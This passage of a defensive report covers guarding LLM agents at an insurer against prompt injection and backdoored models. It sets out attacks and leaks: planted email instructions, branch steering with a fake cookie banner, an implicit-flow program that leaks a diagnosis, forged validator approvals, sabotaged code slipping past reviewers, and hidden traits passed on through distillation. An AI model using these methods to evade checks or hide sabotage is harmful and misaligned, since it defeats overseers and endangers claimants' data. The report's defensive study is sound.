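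FIDES's secrecy guarantee covers only data that the system passes along directly, so an action can still reveal secret information, like the envelope in the surgery example. The developers left this gap on purpose, because closing it would mean blocking almost every publicly visible action once the agent had read anything secret.

### CaMeL writes the whole plan first

CaMeL (Debenedetti et al., 2025) hides more from its planner. The planner writes a complete program before any tool runs, and an interpreter then executes it. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (Tallam and Miller, 2025) describes the program's language as a restricted form of Python. Each value carries a record of where it came from and who may have it, and each tool has a policy function that checks these records before the tool runs.

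Writing the program in advance fixes which tools can run, in what order and under what conditions. It also rules out tasks whose steps depend on the content of the data. If the handler asks the system to follow the instructions in an email, CaMeL's planner can't write the steps because it doesn't see the email. FIDES's planner could open the email, but FIDES's checks would then block most of the useful actions.

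In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) tested the limits of advance planning on agents that operate a computer through its screen. CaMeL's plans for simulated office tasks averaged about 5 tool calls and 4 branches. Plans for screen work averaged about 41 calls and 40 branches, because the planner had to allow for cookie banners, login pages and failed clicks that it couldn't see. Roughly half of each plan never ran. The method retained at most 57% of the performance of frontier models.

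An interpreter that tracks labels is also easy to get wrong. Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *AI Agents, Conversations, and Information Flow*, found two leaks in CaMeL. One is a relative of Denning's example, in which a program reveals a value without copying it. Adapted to the insurer, it looks like this:

```
unsure = True
ill = True
if claim.has_cancer:
    unsure = False
if unsure:
    ill = False
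if ill:
    send_email("outsider@example.com", "ill")
```

If the claimant has cancer, the program sets `unsure` to False and CaMeL marks `unsure` as secret. The program then skips the line that would change `ill`, so `ill` stays True and public, and the email goes out. If the claimant doesn't have cancer, `ill` becomes False and no email goes out. CaMeL treats `ill` as public in both cases, yet the outsider learns the diagnosis.

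The other leak comes from the loop that restarts CaMeL after a failure. An attacker can learn one bit of a secret from whether the policy blocked an attempt. The loop runs outside the interpreter, where nothing tracks labels, so the attacker could repeat this until they had the whole secret.

### What AgentDojo showed

AgentDojo's simulated tasks come in four settings: office work, travel, banking and the chat service Slack. FIDES's developers ran it mainly with OpenAI's GPT-4o. With the policy checks on, FIDES stopped every attack in the suite. (AgentDojo's automatic scoring counted three successes, but the developers inspected them and found that none had broken the policy.)

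A basic planner, in which one model does everything, also stopped every attack under the same checks. Dividing the work made the system more useful, with FIDES completing 50% of the tasks and the basic planner 42%. With o1, a stronger reasoning model, the gap grew from 8 to 16 percentage points. With GPT-4o, however, the basic planner did better on travel tasks because many travel tools are allowed to run in a Low context, so hiding text had drawbacks and little benefit.

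With the policy checks off, FIDES with o1 completed 6.3% fewer tasks than the basic planner. With GPT-4o, the gap was 23.7 points. These gaps include only the tasks lost by working with hidden values, not any lost by enforcing the policies.

Two choices in the test affect how well its results apply elsewhere. The developers labelled a data field unreliable if any AgentDojo attack used it, whereas a real insurer doesn't know in advance which fields attackers will use. They also left constrained decoding out of the planner they tested, so the test provides little evidence about restricted answers.

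Tallam and Miller report that CaMeL originally completed 67% of tasks across AgentDojo. Garby and colleagues reran it on the banking tasks with two newer models. With the checks on, CaMeL stopped every attack in the runs that finished, but it completed only 37.5% of ordinary tasks, compared with 67% and 71% with the checks off.

They also worked out how much of the protection comes from the checks. In 97 of the 144 combinations of a banking task and an attack, the attack needs a tool that a plan for that task would never include. Planning before reading defeats most of these attacks without any labels, so only the other 47 combinations really test the checks. Even the 97 aren't all safe, because one task asks the agent to follow a file's instructions precisely. With the checks off, CaMeL's planner sometimes wrote a program for this task with a branch for every tool, so the file's contents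 could determine which tool ran.

### When every model resists every attack

*Language-Based Agent Control* (Zhou, D'Antoni and Polikarpova, 2026) instead describes a system, ELBA, in which the agent writes programs in Haskell, a language whose *types* specify what kind of value each function accepts and what effects it may have. A type checker rejects any program that breaks these rules before it runs. The insurer could define a type for approved accounts and let only its own lookup tool create values of that type. A payment tool that accepts only this type would then never accept an account number from an email.

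ELBA can also track labels as the program runs. A helper agent that has read unreliable text keeps its tools, but its label limits what it can do with them.

Zhou and colleagues ran ELBA and CaMeL on AgentDojo's Slack tasks with Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8, Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.4. Every model resisted all 105 attacks in both systems, even without policy enforcement. The table compares these results with the earlier ones and gives completion rates for tasks without an attack.

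| System, model and tasks | Completed, checks off | Completed, checks on | Successful attacks, checks off | Successful attacks, checks on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic planner, GPT-4o, all four settings | 84% | 42% | 152 | 0 |
| FIDES, GPT-4o, all four settings | 61% | 50% | 21 | 0 |
| CaMeL, GPT-5.2, banking | 67% | 38% | 1 | 0 |
| CaMeL, four newer models, Slack | 62–81% | 19–29% | 0 | 0 |
| ELBA, four newer models, Slack | 67–86% | 38–48% | 0 | 0 |

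The CaMeL result is weak evidence about the models because CaMeL's structure defeats many attacks by itself. The ELBA result is stronger evidence because ELBA's helper agents read the planted text and can use their tools freely when no policies are applied. For comparison, 60 Slack attacks had succeeded against the basic planner with GPT-4o. But Zhou and colleagues didn't test plain agents or the other three settings.

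AgentDojo's fixed attacks can therefore no longer show which of these designs is safer, at least on the Slack tasks, because even a design that a better attack would defeat gets a perfect score. The benchmark is still useful for measuring how much the checks reduce performance, which with current models is a lot.

One reason to accept this trade-off is that attackers improve too. Zhou and colleagues point to GPT-Red, OpenAI's automated attacker, which consistently got past GPT-5.5's defences, and people hijacked every model in CAISI's contest at least once. Zhou and colleagues therefore also tested what happens after an attack works. They changed ELBA so that when a helper agent encountered a planted instruction, it received only that text as its task. Between 16% and 42% of attacks then succeeded without policies, depending on the model. None of 2,940 attacks succeeded with policies, but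 the agents completed only 40–48% of their tasks, compared with 67–76% without them.

This second test is more relevant to the insurer. AgentDojo's attacks might never trigger a backdoor in B that later makes it misbehave, but a policy check doesn't depend on the cause of the misbehavior.

Kolluri and colleagues add that the usual comparison with undefended agents is unfair to enforcement, because the undefended agents in these tests never have to ask for approval, whereas many real agents ask a person before any serious action. Actions whose labels show that they comply with the policy can go ahead without approval. On AgentDojo, basic label tracking reduced approvals by a factor of up to 1.5 without reducing the number of completed tasks. An agent that also took the policies into account while planning reduced them by a factor of up to 1.9 compared with FIDES.

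### What the LLMbda calculus proves

Garby and colleagues designed LLMbda, a small programming language for agents, to address CaMeL's leaks. An LLMbda program can prompt a model, run code that the model writes, start a separate conversation and label data. The main theorem is a form of *noninterference*. If a program runs twice with inputs that differ only in their secrets, someone who sees only the public results can't tell the two runs apart. The theorem also covers integrity, so changing only the Low inputs can't change a High result. A claimant who rewrites an email therefore can't redirect a payment, unless the program endorsed something from the email.

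Models answer partly at random, so the theorem compares the probabilities of the results. It allows one exception, because a secret may affect whether the program finishes at all, for example when a check stops it. Let P₁(r) and P₂(r) be the probabilities of a public result r in the two cases, and let p and q be the probabilities that the program doesn't finish. Then

½ Σ |P₁(r) − P₂(r)| ≤ (p + q)/2

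where the sum runs over all public results. If the program always finishes, the right-hand side is zero and the probabilities are identical. If it fails to finish 2% of the time with one secret and 4% with the other, the difference is at most 3%.

The theorem covers every LLMbda program, including those a model writes during a run. Garby and colleagues checked the proof by computer, and the proof applies to the same interpreter that calls the model. LLMbda prevents leaks through skipped branches by stopping any program that tries to change something public while acting on a secret. Its retry loop runs inside the language, so a failed attempt passes its labels on to the next one.

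A second theorem covers endorsement. Raising an integrity label can let bad data through, but it can't reveal a secret.

Randori, an agent that Garby and colleagues wrote in LLMbda, tests its program on an imaginary bank account until the program works, and only then runs it on the real one. With GPT-5.2 and label tracking on, Randori completed 75% of the banking tasks, twice as many as CaMeL with its checks on. The comparison somewhat favours Randori because Randori enforces only some of CaMeL's policies.

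Two of 1,296 attacks on Randori succeeded, both on the same task. The user had told the agent to read a file and follow its payment instructions, the attacker had replaced the file's contents, and the agent's program endorsed them. Banning endorsement blocks this attack, but task completion rates fell by 10 to 13 percentage points for the two models that Garby and colleagues tested under a ban. The theorem doesn't determine whether the added security is worth this loss. It assumes that someone has labelled the data correctly and put the right checks in the tools.

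### If the quarantined model is B

FIDES's developers assume that the models are trustworthy and only the data is suspect. Kolluri and colleagues list the user, the planner's model and the tools as trusted. The insurer can accept this assumption of trust for A but not for B.

Most of the design still works if B is the quarantined model. The insurer already has to assume that planted text may take B over completely. A backdoored B, like a hijacked one, can give false answers in the required form, but it can't choose a tool or add a step to the plan.

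The FIDES rule for labeling answers does need to change. It combines the labels of the planner's context and the text, but ignores the label of the model that wrote the answer. If B read a High claim record, FIDES would label B's answer High. A hijacker needs hostile text, but a backdoored B might also lie about reliable documents, so the insurer has to include B's own Low label, as the last step of the routing rule does.

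The quarantined model's answers can also steer which branch of the plan the agent follows. Foerster and colleagues call this *branch steering*. In one of their attacks, an advert imitates a cookie banner, and the quarantined model reports that it is a real one. The plan includes a step to close any cookie banner, so the agent clicks on the advert and lands on the attacker's site without departing from the plan.

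The insurer can prepare for this by assuming that B will give the most harmful answers possible. A plan with three yes-or-no questions has at most eight paths, and a programmer can check that each one is tolerable. Foerster and colleagues also tried having an independent model verify the answers. D could verify B's answers, but C isn't independent of B because the two have the same weights.

Restricted answers also protect secrets less than they seem to. Suppose B reads a confidential file, and the policy lets its yes-or-no answers affect something outsiders can see. B can choose what each answer encodes, so thirty answers are enough to leak any nine-digit number in the file.

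### If the planner is B

Making B the planner is much more dangerous than making it the quarantined model, because FIDES labels a tool call according to what the planner has read. As planner, B reads only reliable input, so its calls are labelled High no matter how unreliable B is.

Suppose the handler asks for a letter to a claimant, and B instead calls the mail tool to send the claim file to a stranger. The stranger isn't allowed to read the file, so the call fails the permitted-flow condition. But the call meets the trusted-action condition, and a sending tool needs only one of the two, so the file goes out even though B's own servers have no outside connection.

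Hiding the email from B still helps a little, because an outsider can't use the email to deliver a backdoor's trigger. But the handler's request could also contain the trigger. Words such as "Tibet", which made DeepSeek-R1's code less secure, could easily appear there.

The insurer could start B's context at Low. B could then send data only to people who may read it, and a person would have to approve every payment. This is reasonably safe, but it gives up the design's main benefit, which was to let the planner act without constant approval.

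LLMbda depends on the starting label in the same way. Code that a model writes gets the label of the conversation it came from, so an account number that B invented in a clean conversation would count as High. Garby and colleagues point out that even a fully compromised model's plan must pass the tools' checks if it contains no endorsements. But those checks rely on labels, and B could write endorsements into the plan unless the insurer forbids them.

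ELBA's types work better here. A payment tool that accepts only approved accounts rejects an invented one, whichever model wrote the program. Zhou and colleagues' proof doesn't depend on the model being honest. With B as planner, the insurer might pay the wrong garage, but only an approved one.

*Trustworthy Agentic AI Requires Deterministic Architectural Boundaries* (Bhattarai and Vu, 2026) recommends treating every model this way. The model proposes an action from a fixed list, code with no AI in it decides whether to allow the action, and other code carries it out.

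The insurer should therefore let A or D plan and use B as the reader. The planner's capability affects how many tasks get completed. With the checks off, FIDES completed 17% more tasks with o1 than with GPT-4o. D may plan any task, but A is probably the better choice when everything the planner needs to see is Internal or Public.

### A boundary that doesn't depend on the model's origin

*Composable Trust for Language Models* treats every model as untrusted, wherever it comes from. Code outside the model takes the operation, such as "summarise this document", from the highest-ranked instruction. This code allows an action only if the inputs that control the action rank high enough. The model's answer is never one of those inputs, so it cannot start an action.

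The proof checks all 8,729 configurations of inputs up to a fixed depth. A low-ranked input could not change the operation or authorise an action in any of them. Combining inputs can only lower their rank, so the result extends to any depth. A supplier that trained its model to cheat would gain no power to act, so the guarantee would hold for B.

This guarantee is stronger than FIDES's because the model does less, with no planner to turn a request into a series of steps. Under this design, the insurer could safely let B summarise emails, but could process claim 4471 only if programmers wrote the steps in advance.

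The proof doesn't cover the text of the answer, so the paper measures that separately, and only on Gemma 4 26B. The model first reduces each lower-ranked input to plain facts, then answers with every input tagged by rank. With this defence, it resisted 94% of planted instructions, up from 27%, while its score on ordinary tasks fell from 77% to 73%. Against attackers who adapted to the defence, it resisted in 87% of 30 scenarios, so the true rate could be anywhere from 70% to 95%. The failures changed only the text, as when the model wrote a haiku instead of summarising the relationship between two characters.

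The model resisted planted falsehoods in 82% of cases, up from 67%, but the sample was too small to rule out chance. These rates would not apply to B, because the tested model cleans its own input. A backdoored B could leave a planted instruction in place or invent a fact.

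## Accepting output from a less trusted model

Everything B writes starts with the label Low, so the "no write up" rule keeps it out of the ledger and the payment system. B's answers can be used there only if someone raises the label of a particular answer, as the insurer did with the invoice total on claim 4471. Raising a label this way is called endorsement, and a careless endorsement undoes the protection that all the other rules provide.

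### Who may raise a label

Biba's strict rules don't allow endorsement. Under "no read down", a High subject can't read B's answer, and a subject that isn't High can't write to a High object. Any person or program that endorses the answer must therefore be exempt from one of these rules, and so is a trusted component. NIST's *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations*, a catalogue of safeguards, calls for "trustworthy regrading mechanisms" to change labels.

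A language model is a poor candidate for the exemption. If D reads B's answer to check it, D takes in Low text, and the low-water mark makes its verdict Low as well. D can still give an opinion, but ordinary code or a person has to decide how much weight to give it. B can't endorse its own answers, and neither can C.

The person responsible for whatever the output will change should decide whether to accept it. For the ledger, that is the head of payments rather than a programmer with a deadline. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026), which sets security rules for Australian government systems, wants users held accountable for every data transfer they perform, and people who endorse a model's output could be held accountable in the same way.

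The evidence for relabeling an answer from B as High has to concern the answer itself. B's Low label already reflects what the insurer knows about B, so a good record on other tasks is a reason to reconsider B's label, but not to accept this answer. The amount of evidence needed depends on what the answer can affect once it is High.

### How a guard between networks works

Governments have the same problem when a secret network needs data from a less secure one. They put a *guard* between the two, as part of a *cross-domain solution*. *Fundamentals of Cross Domain Solutions (CDS)*, a US Defense Department presentation (Adam, 2024), contrasts a guard with a firewall. A firewall normally connects networks at the same level, while a guard connects networks at different levels, filters the content and can change its label.

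The Australian Signals Directorate's *Fundamentals of Cross Domain Solutions* (2019) describes the usual parts. Suppose a claimant emails a photo of a dented car, and the insurer wants it on its isolated servers:

1. The guard blocks everything by default.
2. It ends the connection. The sender's computer communicates only with the guard's outer side, which takes the photo out of the message. The inner side puts it into a new message of its own. An attack that relies on how the original message was built or sent goes no further. Between the two sides there is often a *data diode*, a device that lets data through in one direction only.
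3. It converts the photo into a simple standard format. The picture looks the same but the bytes are different, so malicious code hidden in the file stops working even if nobody knew it was there.
4. It checks the result against a description of what may pass, such as one type of image below a certain size.
5. A second filter repeats the check.
6. If a filter rejects the photo or crashes, the photo stays outside.

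Step 3, conversion, provides much of the protection. The Directorate prefers it to scanning for known threats where possible, and NIST rates it among the most effective defences. Guards also check outgoing data to prevent leaks.

In the United States, the National Security Agency (NSA) sets the requirements for guards under a strategy called Raise the Bar. According to NSA's *National Cross Domain Strategy & Management Office*, the strategy applies to every cross-domain solution that protects classified US government information or is for sale abroad. Its best-known design principles go by the acronym RAIN, which the patent *Fragmented cross-domain solution* expands as redundant, always invoked, independent implementations, and non-bypassable.

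*Redundant* means that if one filter breaks, another still checks the data. *Independent* means that the same flaw is unlikely to break both. NIST defines independence as a different code base with different supporting libraries, for example two image filters from different vendors, running as separate processes. *Always invoked* and *non-bypassable* are reasons to put the filters in series, because NIST warns that with parallel filters some data may get past without going through the right one. The component that carries data from one filter to the next doesn't filter it and only confirms that the previous filter finished successfully.

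Adam estimates that a new cross-domain solution takes at least two to five years to build and costs millions of dollars, and any change to one needs new tests. The insurer doesn't need a certified product, but it can copy the design, which Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) now encourages. NCSC's *Cross domain approach and architecture* (2026) describes cross-domain security as a way of understanding the risks in an organisation's data flows, rather than a single box between two networks. The guidance is for any organisation that expects targeted attacks and would suffer badly from one. Digital Watch's *NCSC publishes new cross-domain architecture guidance* adds that the NCSC envisions a pipeline of functions that each build confidence in the data, and that it is phasing out its older patterns for importing and exporting data.

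### From photos to model output

Conversion works on a photo because the picture survives a change of bytes and the hidden code doesn't. A planted instruction is part of what a text means, so a conversion that keeps the meaning keeps the instruction too. The guard's steps therefore get weaker as a model's output gets freer:

| B's output | Rebuild it as | Let through only | Independent second check |
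|---|---|---|---|
| Yes or no | A new "yes" or "no" written by code | Those two words | D answers the same question |
| Filled form | A new form, field by field | Values of the right type and size that fit the insurer's records | Separate code recalculates totals and dates |
| Free text | Plain characters, with no links or formatting | Text below a set length, with no names or numbers missing from the source | A person compares it with the source |
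| Program code | The same program reprinted in a standard layout, without comments | Changes to named files that use named functions | Tests and a scanner that B had no part in, then a programmer |

Code can verify with certainty that an answer is only a yes or no, and so contains no instruction, but it can't verify that the answer is true. If B and D agree, that is good evidence against an accidental error but much weaker evidence against an attack. If B is wrong 5% of the time, D is wrong 8% of the time and their mistakes are unrelated, both are wrong together in 0.4% of cases. But an email written to deceive B may deceive D too, since attacks that worked on robust models in CAISI's contest tended to work on weaker ones.

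**A filled form** lets code check more, because it can compare the fields with High records. The claim number must exist, the repair can't predate the accident, and the items must add up to the total. Where the insurer already has a reliable value, such as the garage's account number, the code should use that value and discard B's.

For the other fields, a check often limits the damage from a false value without showing whether the value is true. Suppose B reads 1,000 invoices that are really for €400 each, and the code accepts anything up to a list price of €450. A malicious B could cost the insurer at most €50,000. Its amounts would also cluster just below the limit, and the Australian Signals Directorate recommends monitoring traffic for unusual patterns of this sort. An assessor would still have to check whether the garage did the work at all.

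Mechanical checks can only partly verify free text. Code can remove invisible characters and confirm that every figure in a summary also appears in the medical report. But it can't detect that the summary omits the one sentence that matters or attaches the right figure to the wrong injury. Glukhov and colleagues' proof that filters can't reliably catch encoded messages also applies here.

That leaves a human judge, but the Directorate warns that people are unreliable at spotting hidden content without technical help, and that they get worse as the material gets longer or arrives more often. So in most cases it seems better not to endorse free text. The handler can use the summary, which stays Low, to find the right page, but takes any figure for the ledger from the original file.

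**Program code** is harder still, because the insurer runs it rather than just reading it. But it is also the only output on the list that a machine can sometimes prove correct. If someone has written down exactly what a program must do, B can supply a proof along with the program, and a small checker can verify the proof without relying on B. Few companies have such a description of their payment system, and without one the insurer has to rely on tests, which cover only the cases someone thought of.

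### B drafts code for the payment system

The insurer wants to pay repair bills above €5,000 in two instalments. The change depends on a lot of existing code, so splitting the task won't work and B has to write the draft. Getting it into the payment system takes eight steps:

1. A programmer describes the change and writes tests for it. B gets to see only some of the tests, so it can't write code that merely passes them.
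2. B writes its draft in a separate branch, which is Low.
3. The guard copies out the text of the two files that the task concerns. If B has also changed settings, installation scripts or outside software packages, those changes stay behind.
4. A parser reprints the code in the house style and drops the comments, which could otherwise mislead a reviewer, human or model.
5. A checker rejects the draft if it is longer than 200 lines, opens a network connection, starts another program or calls any function that isn't on the task's list.
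6. The tests run on a sealed machine with invented claims. Every new line must run at least once, because a line that never runs might be waiting for a particular claim number.
7. A security scanner from another supplier examines the draft. Then a programmer who didn't write the task reads it.
8. The head of payments endorses that exact version. If anyone changes a character afterwards, the code is Low again.

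Steps 3 to 6 are mechanical. They can show that the draft stays within its limits and works on the tested cases, but not that it is free of subtle mistakes or sabotage. For instance, a condition hidden inside a longer calculation could pass step 6, because the line containing it would run in every test.

For step 7, the insurer would like a capable model to help, but the other three are unsuitable for the same reasons that kept them from writing the code. Even a good model judge would leave a gap. CrowdStrike's grading model was 91% accurate at identifying vulnerable code, and DeepSeek-R1 wrote vulnerable code 19% of the time under neutral prompts. If B were like R1 and the judge were equally accurate on good and bad code, the share of vulnerable programs among those it passed would be

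0.19 × 0.09 / (0.19 × 0.09 + 0.81 × 0.91) ≈ 2.3%

That is a large improvement on 19%, but it applies only if the flaws are accidental, because a saboteur would try to introduce flaws that the judge misses.

Retries make it more likely that a harmful draft will pass review. If each harmful draft has an independent 5% chance of passing and B may submit ten, the probability that at least one passes is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. The insurer should therefore limit the number of attempts and have a person look into repeated failures. The Australian guidance also says that a blocked transfer shouldn't give the sender any security-related feedback. The insurer can report which tests failed, so that B can fix honest mistakes, without revealing which security rule blocked the draft.

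This is a lot of work for a change of 200 lines, and the programmer may be faster alone on a small change. B is worth using when writing the change takes much longer than checking it.

### When the reviewer fails

*Trust propagation and structural containment in Multi-agent LLM pipelines* (Safin, Zisad and colleagues, 2026) measured how far an attack gets when the review doesn't work. In the pipeline tested, a supervisor made of ordinary code passes each task to a researcher, which gathers information. A validator then approves or refuses the task, and an executor carries out approved actions on a database of emails. The researcher and validator are both runs of the model Gemma 4. The team used 60 tasks, 24 of them unsafe, and ran the main tests three times.

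In the first attack, a compromised routine took the validator's place and forged its approval. With nothing else in the way, the executor carried out every unsafe task. Safin and colleagues then put two checks in front of the executor:

- a **signed token**, which ties an approval to one task and works only once
- a **policy check**, which works out from separate rules whether the action is allowed, whatever the validator decided

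With both checks on, the executor carried out none of the unsafe tasks, although the attack still bypassed the validator every time. (It could hardly do otherwise, since the attack consisted of replacing the validator.)

The team then tested each check alone against an attacker who had the signing key. The token alone did no better than no protection, because the attacker could sign a forged approval. The policy check alone did as well as both together. Safin and colleagues conclude that a signature shows where an approval came from, not whether the action is permitted. Tokens may still stop attackers who don't have the key, but the team didn't test that.

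These results follow almost directly from the set-up. In the main tests, the policy check used the same labels that determined which tasks counted as unsafe, so it couldn't be wrong. The team also wrote a second policy without using the labels, listing which actions may touch which data, and it happened to agree with the labels on all 60 tasks. The study is useful for showing where the protection has to be placed, but a real company's rules will have gaps, and the insurer can learn little from the study about how often its own rules would be right.

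The second attack was more realistic. The researcher retrieved a document that contained a forged approval, and the validator read the researcher's summary. The validator approved no unsafe tasks, even with both checks off. But it refused 59.3% of safe tasks with the checks off and 49.1% with them on, a difference that could easily be chance. When another call to the same model removed claims of prior approval before the validator saw them, refusals of safe tasks with the checks on fell to 7.4%. The validator then approved three of the 72 unsafe tasks (4.2%), and the policy check stopped all three. The forged approvals were blatant, and Safin and colleagues expect subtler ones to be harder to catch.

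At the insurer, the token corresponds to the signature of the head of payments on B's code, which records who approved the code but can't make it safe. The insurer therefore also needs separate code between the payment system and the bank to check that each payment goes to a garage on the approved list, is within the list price, and is for a repair nobody has already paid for. B must not be able to change this separate code. If a flaw in the instalment module then gets through all eight steps, the module can pay an approved garage too early or too much, but it can't empty the account.

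### When the output becomes training data

D does the insurer's most sensitive work and is the weakest of the four models. The insurer could improve it through *distillation*, in which one model learns from another's answers. B could write several thousand summaries of invented medical claims, and the insurer could train D on them. If doctors checked every summary and found nothing wrong, the summaries might deserve a High label as reading material, but there is good evidence that they wouldn't deserve one as training data.

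In *Subliminal Learning*, Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) used a "teacher" model that preferred owls to generate sequences of numbers. They then trained a "student" model on the numbers, and it came to prefer owls too. In the usual set-up, as described in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026), a prompt gives the teacher a trait, such as an obsession with cats, and the teacher then continues lists like "845, 778, 982". The student never sees the prompt, but may later answer a question about its favourite animal with "Purrfect! Cats, of course!"

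*Nature* published the work in April 2026 as *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*. The trait passed to the student even after the researchers removed references to it. When they used a misaligned teacher, one with broadly harmful behaviour, the student still gave harmful answers even though they had filtered out numbers with negative associations. Both numbers and code can carry traits, according to the original abstract, which is quoted in Language Log's *Like learning physics by watching Einstein do yoga*.

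Cloud and colleagues say the effect occurs only if teacher and student share a base model. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) offers an explanation. A *steering vector* is a direction in a model's internal activity that produces a trait when someone adds it. The teacher's trait pushes its activity in such a direction, which slightly changes the numbers it writes. A student with the same internals can predict those numbers better by shifting in the same direction, so it picks up the trait. The same direction represents something else in a different model, and the paper found that vectors carried over less reliably between models. It also found that traits which steering couldn't produce, such as a love of giraffes, didn't pass to students either.

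*Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models* (2026) reproduced the effect and found that its strength depends on the trait, the task and the model. One model, Ministral, didn't show it at all. Transmission became stronger when the teacher had a smaller range of numbers to choose from. Restricted answers keep instructions out of a planner's context in FIDES, but this result suggests that they wouldn't make training data safe.

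*Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* attributes the effect to LoRA, a training method that saves compute by adjusting a small add-on and leaving the original weights alone. If that is right, the insurer might avoid the problem by training all of D's weights. But the clearest early results came from OpenAI's models, and OpenAI doesn't disclose how its training service works, so the explanation is hard to check for those results. *Subliminal Learning in Vision-Language Models* (2026) extends the experiments to models that also process images. In those models, training only the first language layer didn't transmit the trait, although it had been enough in text-only models.

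A fondness for owls is harmless, but other traits can also pass from teacher to student. *Beyond Owls* (2026) reports that a backdoor, a tendency to hack in an agent's environment and an improved ability to count letters all passed this way, though small changes to the set-up could make the effect disappear. In most of these studies the researchers gave the teacher its trait on purpose, and traits that arise by themselves may behave differently.

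D and B come from different developers, so the shared-base condition makes a transfer from B to D less likely, but it doesn't rule one out. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) notes that its tests always use a teacher and student with the same base, which makes them less like practical distillation, where the bases often differ. Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) report in *Phantom Transfer* that a hidden preference can pass between model families and survive 11 defences that work on the data, so they also recommend checking provenance and auditing the trained model. The insurer also has to check whether B and D share a base, since makers don't always disclose a model's base, as with Composer 2.

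These results explain why a content filter can't justify endorsing training data. There may be nothing wrong in the content for the filter to find. No single number refers to owls. The trait lies in slight statistical preferences spread across thousands of examples, and these may affect only a model with the right internals. The doctors could read every summary carefully and still miss such a trait.

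An endorsement should therefore state what it is for. A summary that is High for a claims handler to read keeps its author's label when someone uses it for training:

ω(trained model) = min(ω(original model), ω(data), ω(every model that wrote any of the data))

The last term uses the authors' labels, and no check of the text can raise it. Under this rule, if D learns from B's summaries, it becomes Low until the insurer tests it again. The insurer could have A write the summaries instead, since A is High and the claims are invented. However, nobody outside A's maker can check A for hidden traits.

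The rule works only if the insurer still knows who wrote what. B's summaries may sit in claim files for years, next to letters by staff, until someone collects the files to train D's successor. If the files record only that a person approved the summaries, the insurer can no longer tell that B wrote them. The record of authorship has to stay with a text permanently, even after an endorsement has raised its label.

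## Sending sensitive work to a less trusted model

Suppose a claimant says that a fall at work permanently damaged their shoulder. The claim file contains forty pages of medical history, including an operation on the same shoulder eight years earlier, and the insurer has to work out which of the two explains the damage. D may read the file but isn't good enough at this kind of reasoning. A is, but the file is Confidential + Medical, and A may read nothing above Internal. The insurer has five choices:

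| Choice | What A receives | For | Against |
|---|---|---|---|
| Redact | The file without names, addresses and numbers | Code can do most of the work | The medical history may still identify the claimant |
| Generalise | "A manual worker in their fifties" instead of an exact age and job | Keeps most of what A needs | Someone has to judge how vague is vague enough |
| Ask a partial question | "How often does this operation cause weakness years later?" | Reveals the least | D has to know what to ask and how to use the answer |
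| Bring a stronger model in-house | Nothing | The file never leaves | The insurer needs hardware, and evidence about the new model |
| Refuse | Nothing | No leak is possible | A doctor has to do the work |

For the fourth choice, the insurer could use B, which already runs on its servers. It can't install A, because A's maker keeps the weights private. B missed the Medical category by one point of the risk index. If the insurer improved its label-checking software to something like class B3, B could read every medical file, and a doctor could check its Low answers. With thousands of such claims a year, this seems better than deciding thousands of times what to send to A.

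The first three choices all send A something that depends on the file. Under Denning's rule, even a general question about shoulder operations keeps the file's label if D wrote the question after reading the file, because the choice of question shows what the file contains. Someone therefore has to declassify the question before A receives it.

Some requests can avoid this step. *RTBAS* (Zhong, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent with a screener that picks out the passages of the context that the next tool call needs. The system hides the rest before the model writes the call, so the call carries only the labels of the passages that remain. It asks the user only if the call would still break the policy. On AgentDojo, the system stopped every attack that violated the policy, and the agent completed about 2% fewer tasks. If the screener hides too much, the call gets worse but the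 hidden text stays secret. That failure is safer than a mistake in Sightline, which removes labels from text that the model has already seen. Answering the shoulder question requires the medical history, though, so hiding passages won't work there.

### Who may release what

Governments have formal procedures for declassification. In the United States, Executive Order 13526 (2009) gave the power to declassify a document to the official who classified it, that official's successor or supervisor, and people the agency head had appointed in writing. Reviewers had to consider whether a release would still harm national security, and they referred passages from another agency back to that agency. The released copy showed the old marking crossed out, the person or guide that authorised the release, and the date.

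At the insurer, the equivalent official is the head of medical claims, not the handler who wants an answer from A. The record should include the exact text that A received, because a later reviewer may need to know what the vendor has learned about a claimant.

Sabelfeld and Sands (2005), in *Dimensions and Principles of Declassification*, sorted release policies by four questions: what the system releases, who controls the release, where in the system it happens, and when. For shoulder claims, the insurer might answer them like this:

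- **What:** the type of injury, the type of operation, the years between them and the claimant's age band.
- **Who:** the head of medical claims, who approves this list of four fields.
- **Where:** only in the program that sends requests to A, and only from Confidential + Medical to Internal.
- **When:** once per claim, after the claimant has agreed to outside processing.

A policy that answers only some of these questions has gaps. If it specifies who may release data but not what they may release, one careless approval can send the whole file. If it specifies what may be released but not when, the vendor could receive the same four fields every month and see which of them change. If it answers all four questions, the head of medical claims makes one decision for thousands of claims, and ordinary code can check each request against it.

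### Robust declassification

An attacker might also try to cause a release. Declassification is *robust* if unreliable input can neither trigger it nor affect what it reveals. Microsoft's example is its rule for posting to a Teams channel. An agent can declassify information by itself only in a trusted context, where no attacker has had a chance to request it. If the context is untrusted and some of the channel's members aren't allowed to read the message, a person decides, using a dialog that names the people who would gain access. Robustness addresses only part of the "who" question and none of the other three.

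At the insurer, the claimant's account of the fall is Low. Once D has read it, a robust rule stops D from sending A anything about the medical file without a person's approval, since the account could contain instructions to do so. Nearly every claim includes such an account, so staff would have to approve nearly every request. The insurer can avoid this with two runs of D. The first reads only the High medical records and fills in the four fields for A. The second reads the claimant's account and has no connection to A.

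### Letting a local model rewrite the request

Four fixed fields won't suit every question. Several research teams have instead had a local model rewrite each request before it goes to an outside model. *PAPILLON* (Li, Raghuram and colleagues, 2024) started this line of work. Its local model writes a new request without the private details, the outside model answers it, and the local model combines that answer with the original request. For example, a user pasted in a message about a named customer's clothes and asked for a paraphrase. The local model sent the outside model only a request to paraphrase a message about "a customer's attire and a suit for sale".

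PAPILLON was tested on 237 real requests to ChatGPT that contained names, employers and similar details. With Llama-3.1-8B as the local model, its answers were at least as good as ChatGPT's original ones for 85.5% of requests, and 7.5% of the private details reached the outside model. The outside model alone scored 88.2% with the full requests and 77.2% with the details blacked out. The local model alone scored 81.5%, so consulting the outside model improved the result by only four points.

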